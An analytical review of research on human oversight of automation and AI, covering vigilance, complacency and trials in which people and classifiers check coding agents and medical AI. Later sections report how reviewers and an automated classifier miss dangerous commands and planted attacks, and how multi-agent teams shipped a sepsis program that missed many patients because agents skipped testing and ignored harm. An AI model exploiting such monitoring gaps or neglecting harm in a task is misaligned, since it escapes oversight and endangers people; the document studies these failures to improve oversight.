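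Mackworth sat servicemen in front of a blank dial whose pointer moved one step each second. Twelve times in every half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the men had to press a key when they saw it. Over a two-hour watch, they detected about 85% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and just under 75% after that, with most of the drop happening by the second half-hour.

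Giving the men a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. Klein and Feltmate report that urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Noyes, in a history of human supervisory control, writes that shorter watches also helped, as did amphetamines for a while. In a 1958 experiment with a similar clock, 30-second breaks every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

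The right remedy depends on the cause of the decline, which is disputed. If watchers have only grown reluctant to report doubtful signals, a supervisor can ask them to report more and accept some false alarms. That won't help if they have stopped looking. Klein and Feltmate note an early suggestion that reluctance matters more when events come slowly, and loss of sensitivity when they come fast. But a watcher who daydreams for a few minutes reports nothing, right or wrong, which in the data looks much like a mixture of reluctance and lost sensitivity.

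### Leaving the watching to a machine

Unlike Mackworth's men, the participants in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) had a machine to rely on. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to notice any malfunction the system missed.

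For some participants, the system always caught the same share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system noticed about a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four-fifths for people whose system kept changing.

Applied to rounded figures, the earlier formula for residual harm suggests that people let fewer malfunctions through with the changing system than with the better constant system, even though the changing system itself missed more. The better constant system missed 12.5% of malfunctions. If its users caught a third of those, about 8% of all malfunctions went unnoticed. The changing system missed 28% on average, but its users caught four-fifths of those, which leaves less than 6%.

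Participants also became complacent with the system that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so high reliability can't be the whole cause. People may stop paying attention to a machine that behaves the same way all the time. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor, and they noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Parasuraman and Riley later listed factors that affect monitoring, including workload, the machine's reliability and consistency, and how visibly it displays its state.

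Real autopilots miss far fewer than one malfunction in eight, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often people would catch the ones they miss. But it shows that a person can become a poor monitor within half an hour, which is much too soon for fatigue from a working day or any loss of skill to be the cause.

### When there is almost nothing to find

As a machine improves, its overseer sees fewer errors. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested how well people find things that rarely appear, using pictures somewhat like the X-ray images that airport screeners see. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

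The miss rate roughly quadrupled, but targets became 50 times rarer. In 1,000 pictures, the searchers would miss about 35 of 500 targets in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second. The prevalence effect therefore cancelled only a small part of the benefit from having fewer targets.

When errors are much rarer, worse detection may cancel most or all of the gain from reducing them. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found items in 92% of cases when they appeared more than 1% of the time, but in only 27% when they appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If an item appears in 1% of bags and players miss it 8% of the time, they miss it in 0.08% of all bags. If another appears in 0.15%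 and they miss it 73% of the time, they miss it in 0.11%. The comparison is rough because the detection rates are averages over groups of items, and rare items may also have been harder to recognise.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that searchers often see the target just after pressing the key for "nothing there". They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer.

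| Share of pictures with a target | Missed, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When participants could correct their answers, the remaining effect of rarity was too small to distinguish from chance. This is encouraging for reviewers who can reopen a case, but participants answered in under three seconds on average, while a radiologist usually spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Slips of the finger therefore probably explain few of the cancers that radiologists miss. Wolfe's group later found that searchers still often missed some kinds of rare target, even when they could correct themselves.

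Another explanation is that people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people in an online experiment search for a coloured T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. But the researchers could not control whether people's minds wandered, and doing badly might itself cause mind wandering.

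If mind wandering is the main cause, an "undo" button will help much less than a break, because a person who never took in the picture won't notice the mistake. The two experiments also differed in speed and in the kind of picture, so each explanation could be right for a different kind of task.

Feedback can make people worse at spotting rare targets. Mackworth's watchers did better when they were told their results, but people searching for rare targets are mostly told that nothing was there, and they learn to expect nothing. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which drivers were more likely to miss road hazards when the hazards were rare, but only if the drivers got feedback. It also cites a study in which feedback made both novices and experts more reluctant to report rare abnormal blood cells. If a company tells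 its reviewers after every approval that the action was harmless, it may be training them to approve.

### How attention drifts away

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined such findings into a model based on attention. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person starts with some tendency to rely on the machine. It depends on the machine's reliability and consistency, on the person's attitude to technology, and on the workload.
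2. Other tasks compete for attention. Steering goes wrong as soon as the pilot neglects it, while the engine gauges seem to look after themselves, so attention moves to the steering.
3. The person checks the gauges less often, or looks at them without taking in what they show.
4. The machine is usually right, so nothing bad happens. This rewards the person for not checking and strengthens the tendency in step 1.
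5. Eventually the machine fails. If the person notices, trust falls and checking increases. If not, the failure goes through.

If a machine errs once in every 1,000 actions, a person who never checks its work will miss nothing in 999 of them and may not notice the one error. The person therefore gets the lesson in step 4 far more often than the correction in step 5.

Complacency appears under multiple-task load because step 2 requires another task that competes with the automated one. This fits the 1993 experiment, in which people who only had to monitor did it well. But performance can also decline when monitoring is the only task, as it did for Mackworth's men, who had only the clock to watch.

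Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices. Experts can steer with less effort, but they still can't look at two places at once, and years of working with a reliable machine give them more time to learn that checking is unnecessary. Simple practice doesn't prevent complacency either, because people who practise with a machine that works get better at the manual tasks but learn again that checking is unnecessary.

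Automation bias involves the same lapse of attention when people use a decision aid. It produces *omission* errors, in which the person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, and *commission* errors, in which the person follows a wrong recommendation. Some people follow it without looking at the data that contradict it. Others look at the data and still follow it, apparently because the aid's answer has already shaped what they see. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer may therefore not provide an independent check.

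The model predicts whether the catch rate will rise or fall, but not by how much. An engineer who needs a figure for a safety case still has to measure it.

### The job that automation leaves behind

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that these weaknesses follow from how engineers divide the work. They automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch a machine that seldom fails and take over when it does.

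Bainbridge cited vigilance research to show that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over from the automation is also hard, because the operator has had little recent practice, knows less about what the plant has been doing than someone running it by hand would, and must act when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Engineers often automate a task because a machine makes better or faster decisions than people do, and then ask a person to judge whether the machine's decisions are right.

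Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which needs a person least often, may require the greatest investment in training that person. She argued this from industrial experience and earlier research, and ran no experiment to test it. It implies that improving the machine while cutting the training budget is dangerous, though managers have an obvious reason to do both.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

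Bainbridge's argument suggests that the more work a machine does, the better things go normally and the worse they go when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall". Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested it in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

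They ranked automation as higher when it covered a later stage of a task or when the machine had a larger role within any stage. In a hospital system, for instance, the stages might be drawing attention to abnormal symptoms, combining them into a diagnosis, recommending a treatment, and delivering the drug through a pump.

For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure always rises with more automation and −1 if it always falls. The average was 0.51 for performance when the automation worked and −0.34 for performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand. Awareness of the situation also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29), as did workload (−0.24), though the workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. A coding agent goes well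 beyond this because it both decides what to change and makes the change.

Only about half of the experiments tested recovery by hand, and several of those found no effect on it. A rank correlation also measures how consistently performance fell, but not by how much. It would be −1 if every experiment found a small loss, but weaker if half found a very large loss and the rest found none.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, thought the evidence for complex work was weak. They tested the model with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. In an earlier exchange with another critic, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers can't predict control room performance by scaling up results from simple tasks. They preferred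 to study real work first and draw design principles from it.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who had done the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation) that the simulation, measures and results did not support such a strong conclusion. A fair test of the trade-off needs automation that clearly helps in normal running and then clearly fails. If the extra automation made little difference while it worked, operators would lose little when it stopped.

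Sample size is also a problem, because few plants can spare many licensed crews for an experiment. If more automation worsened recovery by half a standard deviation, and ten crews each tried both versions, a standard test would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. A Bayesian analysis could show whether the data support "no effect" or are too few to tell.

The simulator study is still a good reason not to apply the 2014 averages directly to professionals. Trained crews talk to each other, follow procedures and have several independent displays, which could help them recover faster. To claim that its own staff would recover faster, a company would need to test them on failures of its own system.

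### Is complacency a real thing?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the way researchers had identified complacency. A person with several things to watch should look at a reliable one less often. Even someone who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the reliable one fails, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Researchers first need to work out how often the person should look at it. Looking less often than that is complacent, and looking more often is a waste of attention that Moray called scepticism.

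A simple calculation shows what such a standard could look like. Suppose a fault remains until someone checks, faults arrive at a rate λ per hour, each hour of an unnoticed fault costs *h*, and each check costs *k*. Someone who checks every *T* hours finds a fault after *T*/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is about

*k*/*T* + λ*hT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*k*/(λ*h*)).

If a check costs 1 unit, an unnoticed fault costs 50 units an hour, and faults arrive once in 100 hours on average, the best interval between checks is two hours. If engineers improve the machine so that faults arrive once in 400 hours, the best interval becomes four hours. The person checking then takes twice as long on average to find each fault, but the cost of unnoticed faults halves, from 0.5 to 0.25 units an hour. A researcher who measured only the delay might call this person complacent.

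So under these assumptions it is reasonable to check less often as the machine improves, but only by the square root of the improvement. After a fourfold improvement, a person could reasonably check half as often, but a quarter as often would be too little. If checking takes effort from the operator and an unnoticed fault harms somebody else, the best interval between checks for the operator will be longer than the best interval for the public.

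Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected more broadly in 2004 that complacency is a folk model, an everyday label that seems to explain an error but only renames it. For example, an investigator might say that an operator missed an alarm because of complacency, when the only evidence of complacency is the missed alarm. No experiment can prove this kind of explanation wrong, and investigators can apply it to almost any accident. Dekker and Hollnagel made similar complaints about "situation awareness".

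Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, mainly to defend the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure these states separately from performance, that experiments could have contradicted the theories about them, and that they require different remedies. An overloaded operator needs less work, while one who trusts a machine too much needs better information about its errors.

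Researchers can study complacency without inferring it from errors if they record what people look at. Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman tracked the eyes of air-traffic controllers who worked with an automatic aid, and found that controllers who missed a conflict between aircraft had looked at the radar less. Because the study measured attention separately from the missed conflict, it avoids the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel criticize in inferring complacency from an error alone. Moray and Inagaki's criticism still applies, because even good eye-tracking data doesn't show how much looking would have been enough.

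### Which countermeasures work, and for how long

**Failures in training.** If people become complacent because they never see the machine fail, trainers can show them failures. Jennifer Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tried this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong, but they still did not check everything they needed to. The experiment was too short to show whether the habit would survive months of correct advice, and the attentional model predicts that it would fade.

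Airport scanners in many countries project false images of guns or bombs into real luggage as test signals and notify the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied this method in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, with students who searched for letters. In one experiment, inserted targets raised detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms.

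The benefit depended on which targets the researchers inserted. When students had to look for both Ts and Os but all the inserted targets were of one kind, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that inserted targets drew people's eyes first to things that resembled them, but did not make people search more of the picture. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* likewise concluded that adding unimportant targets was not a good way to stop people from missing important ones.

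This is a problem for the earlier plan to measure a code reviewer's catch rate with planted errors. If a company keeps planting the same kinds of error, its reviewers will get better at finding those, and the measured rate will overstate how often they catch other kinds. The method also needs many planted errors. If real errors occur once in 10,000 actions and the company wants one in every ten actions under review to contain an error, it has to plant about 1,100 errors for every 10,000 real actions.

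Becker and colleagues measured the benefit only while they kept inserting targets. Wolfe's group had earlier inserted a short burst of frequent targets with feedback, and people continued to find more rare targets in later blocks of the same experiment. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that this was the only one of the group's seven remedies that worked, and that it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, the relevant comparison is double reading, which some clinics already use. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading.

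Several of the more obvious ways to make people search harder have failed to remove the prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which researchers showed searchers which parts of a picture they had not looked at, split the picture in two, or made people wait before answering. Asking people to pick the item most like the target did remove the effect, but then they picked something in every picture. When researchers also asked whether the item really was a target, the effect came back.

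People in the 1993 experiment stayed alert when the automation's reliability varied, but deliberately making an aircraft's warning system less reliable for half of every flight would be unacceptable. An operator could imitate the variation with simulated failures, but would again face the problem of choosing realistic ones.

**Returning the task to manual control.** In adaptive automation, a task moves back and forth between the machine and the person. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe this in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* as a way to keep automation's benefits while reducing its drawbacks. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested it in 1996 with the same kind of flight simulation, over three half-hour sessions. For the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at noticing the automation's failures. Some participants then handled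 the engine gauges manually for ten minutes before the automation took over again. They noticed significantly more of its failures for the remaining 40 minutes or so.

Ten minutes of manual work might be worthwhile in a control room if it improves monitoring for the next 40 minutes. But the experiment ended while the benefit was still present, so the results don't show when an operator should schedule the next manual turn. Manual control is also harder to arrange when the machine works much faster than a person. Writing code by hand for ten minutes may make a reviewer more alert, but in that time the agent may add several hours' worth of changes to the queue.

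## Controlled trials of people supervising fallible AI

People in the older experiments watched dials, gauges and cluttered pictures. More recently, researchers have run trials in which doctors, data analysts and software testers check AI systems that make mistakes. Such trials can show that people catch few errors from the start or that they catch fewer over time, but most show only that the catch rate was low. A safety case can allow for a low catch rate more easily than for a falling one.

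### A failing heart-sound program

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people (30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students) to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants also saw answers from what they believed was an AI program that had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The researchers had edited these answers so that nine of the first ten were correct, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

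Half of the participants saw the program's answer before they heard the recording. The others had to give their own answer before seeing the program's, and could then revise it. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to stop people from accepting the program's answer without thinking about the case.

Average accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Among participants who answered before seeing the program's answer, the accuracy of their initial answers did not change significantly, and from the second block onwards it was higher than accuracy with the program's help. Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported the program's decline unprompted. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed the decline.

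Having people judge first, a form of cognitive forcing, did not help. In the last block, people who had judged first were right 52.1% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 64.6% for the other group. The program was wrong every time in that block, so anyone who changed an answer to agree with it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of judging first that runs from about 27 points worse to 2 points better. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the evidence of harm is weak.

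Participants became less confident in their own first answers, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the program.

The trial doesn't show that people became less alert. In the last block, every answer from the program was wrong, so the catch rate equals the accuracy, 58.3%. In the first block there was only one error to catch, so the accuracy says little about the catch rate. Suppose participants caught 58.3% of errors throughout and agreed with 84% of the program's correct answers. Their accuracy in the first block would then be

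0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 58.3% ≈ 81%,

about what the researchers measured. The whole fall in accuracy could therefore come from the growing number of errors, with no change in how well people caught them.

Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the later ones. Unassisted accuracy stayed steady, which is evidence against tiredness. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had broken. This makes it hard to tell how much of the result came from the bad advice alone. However, people who judged first did no worse on the mismatched recordings until they saw the program's answer.

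The program's failure was far more abrupt than most real drift. Its accuracy fell from 90% to zero within 40 cases, whereas the veterans' hospital model declined over four years. A slow decline would presumably be harder to notice. On the other hand, hospital doctors have test results and other patient information that the laboratory task left out. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, but experience made no measurable difference to the results.

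Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. A supervised system should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In the first block, people and the program together were less accurate than the program alone (81.5% against 90%). In the later blocks, they were less accurate than people working without the program. A hospital could have improved accuracy by using the program alone at first and people alone later, but it would have needed to know when the program began to fail.

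Asking doctors to judge each case before seeing the program's answer could help a hospital notice that the program has become less accurate. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the program's. The two would disagree on 26% of cases in the first block, 44% in the second, 50% in the third and 80% in the last. One doctor might attribute the early increase to chance. A hospital that pooled 500 cases from each block would see disagreements rise from about 130 in the first to about 220 in the second, far too large an increase to attribute to chance. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect such failures.

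### Approving a coding agent's commands

Programmers who use a coding agent may have to approve its commands one at a time, often dozens in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on this with 1,053 professional testers. The company hired them through a research vendor to use its coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

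The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Unlike the heart-sound trial, this experiment used one planted command per session, so an increase in errors can't explain the decline.

Testers caught so few dangerous commands at the start that most of the harm would have occurred even if they had stayed as alert as they were then. By the earlier formula for residual harm, if an agent proposed 1,000 dangerous commands, about 830 would get past testers early in a session and about 950 later on, so harm would rise by about 14%.

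It is also uncertain whether individual testers became less careful. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random, or how many testers got past 50 requests. Suppose that 80% of testers read carefully and catch 20% of dangerous commands throughout a session, while the rest click quickly and catch 5% throughout. Early in a session, the average would be 17%. If only the quick clickers got past 50 requests, the average after that point would be 5%. These averages would match Anthropic's figures even though no tester had become less careful.

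A cleaner experiment would give every tester the same number of requests and randomly assign where the dangerous command appears among them. It would also have to count people who quit before reaching that command.

The testers had little reason to protect code that wasn't theirs, and some may have guessed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Higher stakes might have made them more careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions, some with access to an AI that gave wrong answers. People with the AI were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made them follow the AI less, but they still admitted they didn't know far less often than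 people without it.

Other features of Anthropic's experiment probably made the task easier than real work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which made them easier to spot than subtly harmful ones.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in an announcement that an automated check would replace manual approval by default for many customers, and evidence that people are poor reviewers supports that decision. According to the company, business users who adopted the check completed about 25% more code changes. Anthropic recorded the approvals, which gives some protection against bias, but outsiders would need the commands and session records to check the decline.

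People can come to rely on AI less as they get used to it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) compared experts who received AI advice continuously with experts whose AI sometimes withheld it. On questions that the experts had first answered wrongly, those with continuous advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. In the other group, acceptance rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%. The advice would have helped in these cases, so the growing reluctance made the experts' answers worse. A company therefore can't assume that its reviewers will drift towards approving everything, because they may also start to ignore good warnings.

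### Low catch rates from the start

Trials with doctors mostly compare good advice with bad advice over a single session. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

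Doctors offered error-free chatbot advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted the chatbot, so the drop was presumably larger among those who read the faulty advice.

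The training therefore did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than none.

Radiologists have done even worse when given wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

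| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made the radiologists less vigilant, as the attentional model predicts. But all of them saw those ten suggestions, so there was no comparison group that started without them.

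How often people catch an AI's errors differs a great deal between tasks. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot with mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. It contrasts this result with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists classified skin images and relied little on AI overall. A company can't assume that its staff will catch errors at the rate measured in another profession, or infer their rate from a survey of how much they trust the AI.

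### Helping people check

A warning about a specific case may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in the advice for three cases. Half of the doctors also received a two-part nudge, which showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

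Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the 14-point loss in the 2025 trial, but the two trials used different chatbots and made different comparisons, so the nudge did not necessarily recover half the loss. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

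The traffic light also gives the doctor another automated signal to trust. Researchers had planted the errors in this trial, and other language models could often have recognised them. If all the models made the same mistake on their own, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. Doctors might also stop reading the recommendations after months of reliable lights, and a trial with six cases could not test for this.

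Reviewers who do more research do not necessarily judge AI better either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied two simple procedures for scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI on tasks they would struggle to judge unaided. Neither procedure had an overall advantage in two experiments. In the main experiment, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after doing their own research online, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers stress that more elaborate procedures might still work.

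### Influence that reviewers don't notice

A reviewer can also follow an AI's lead on questions that have no single right answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts were asked to work with Claude Code to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. They had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options, such as whether to measure crops per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option Claude Code would favour, and it then made the best honest case for that option.

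The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On average, 86% of analysts chose a given option when their agent favoured it, and about 14% did when their agent favoured the alternative. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more popular one.

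More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully reveal its influence. A safety case should therefore not use reviewers' own reports as evidence that they judged independently.

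Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the 86% can't be used to calculate how often people catch an agent's errors. Some analysts may have followed the agent to save time on a fictional problem. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This weakens the usual protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data, although an effect of 72 percentage points is unlikely to depend on such choices.

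### Whether automated reviewers do better

If people miss most dangerous commands, a company might use another program to check commands. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, Anthropic also ran an automated classifier on the same planted commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and that rate did not change with session length.

Catch rates alone favour a reviewer that blocks too much, since a program that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic does not give a false-alarm rate for this comparison. Programmers would also be tempted to switch off a classifier that often blocked harmless work.

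Keeping a person as a second check would have added very little. The testers stopped 137 (15%) of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that it missed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to recognise too, so a safety case should not treat the two checks as independent.

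Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That could work if they check a few important requests more carefully than the testers checked a long series of routine ones, but the experiment did not test this.

Some deliberate attacks also get past the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of the attacks, so the miss rate may be higher for new attacks of the same kind. But it could be much lower in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

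Agents that share a larger project may check much less than the classifier, which has one job and the power to block a command. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for it to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

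With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, but only 1 and 5 points with the remaining two. When the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't use tests of one agent, or a team's results on a different task, to predict how safely that team will work.

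The teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished sepsis program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agent's estimated advantage over the team, averaged across models, shrank by 84%, from 24.1 to 3.9 points. They attribute the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else.

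The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. A language model classified the agents' behaviour from their transcripts, and it had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its classifications. For the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap with only one of the five models.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any file, and have the manager write a safety document for the team. The document alone helped less and hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. Srinivasan and colleagues think the document made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

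The tests covered only Anthropic's models and did not measure whether agents check less as a project goes on. The teams had this weakness from the start, so automated reviewers can have a low catch rate without becoming tired or bored.

Anthropic's 89% applies only to the version of the classifier it tested. A developer can measure the rate again by running the same thousand commands through each new version, which is much cheaper than recruiting another thousand testers for a human trial. The repeated test is fair only if nobody has adjusted the classifier to catch those particular commands.

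## Field data on approvals, alerts and lost skills

People in a trial supervise a system the way researchers have arranged, while people at work can approve requests without reading them, switch off the requests or stop watching. Companies and hospitals record some of these choices, but their records rarely show how many harmful actions got through.

### Auto-approval and interruptions

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent when they disliked what it was doing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among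 people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

These figures could mean that users scrutinise the agent less over time. On this reading, they stop checking its commands because it usually does well, as Parasuraman and Manzey's model of complacency predicts, and they interrupt more often only because they no longer refuse commands in advance. Anthropic leans towards a different explanation, in which experienced users move from approving commands in advance to monitoring the agent as it works and stepping in when something goes wrong.

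The reasons users interrupt the agent give some support to the idea that they actively monitor it. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If beginners and experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, interruptions that inform or correct the agent rise from about 1.6% of turns for beginners to 2.9% for experienced users. But users who notice that a program doesn't work may not be watching for dangerous commands.

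Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed beginners towards approving each action. The two groups may also be different kinds of people. The data cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February 2026 averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the tool from the start. The Decoder considered the rise in interruptions small.

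The interruption rate doesn't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. Suppose two users each interrupt 90 of 1,000 turns, a rate of 9%, and the agent makes a serious mistake in 20 of the 1,000. One user stops 18 of the mistakes, while the other interrupts at random and stops about two.

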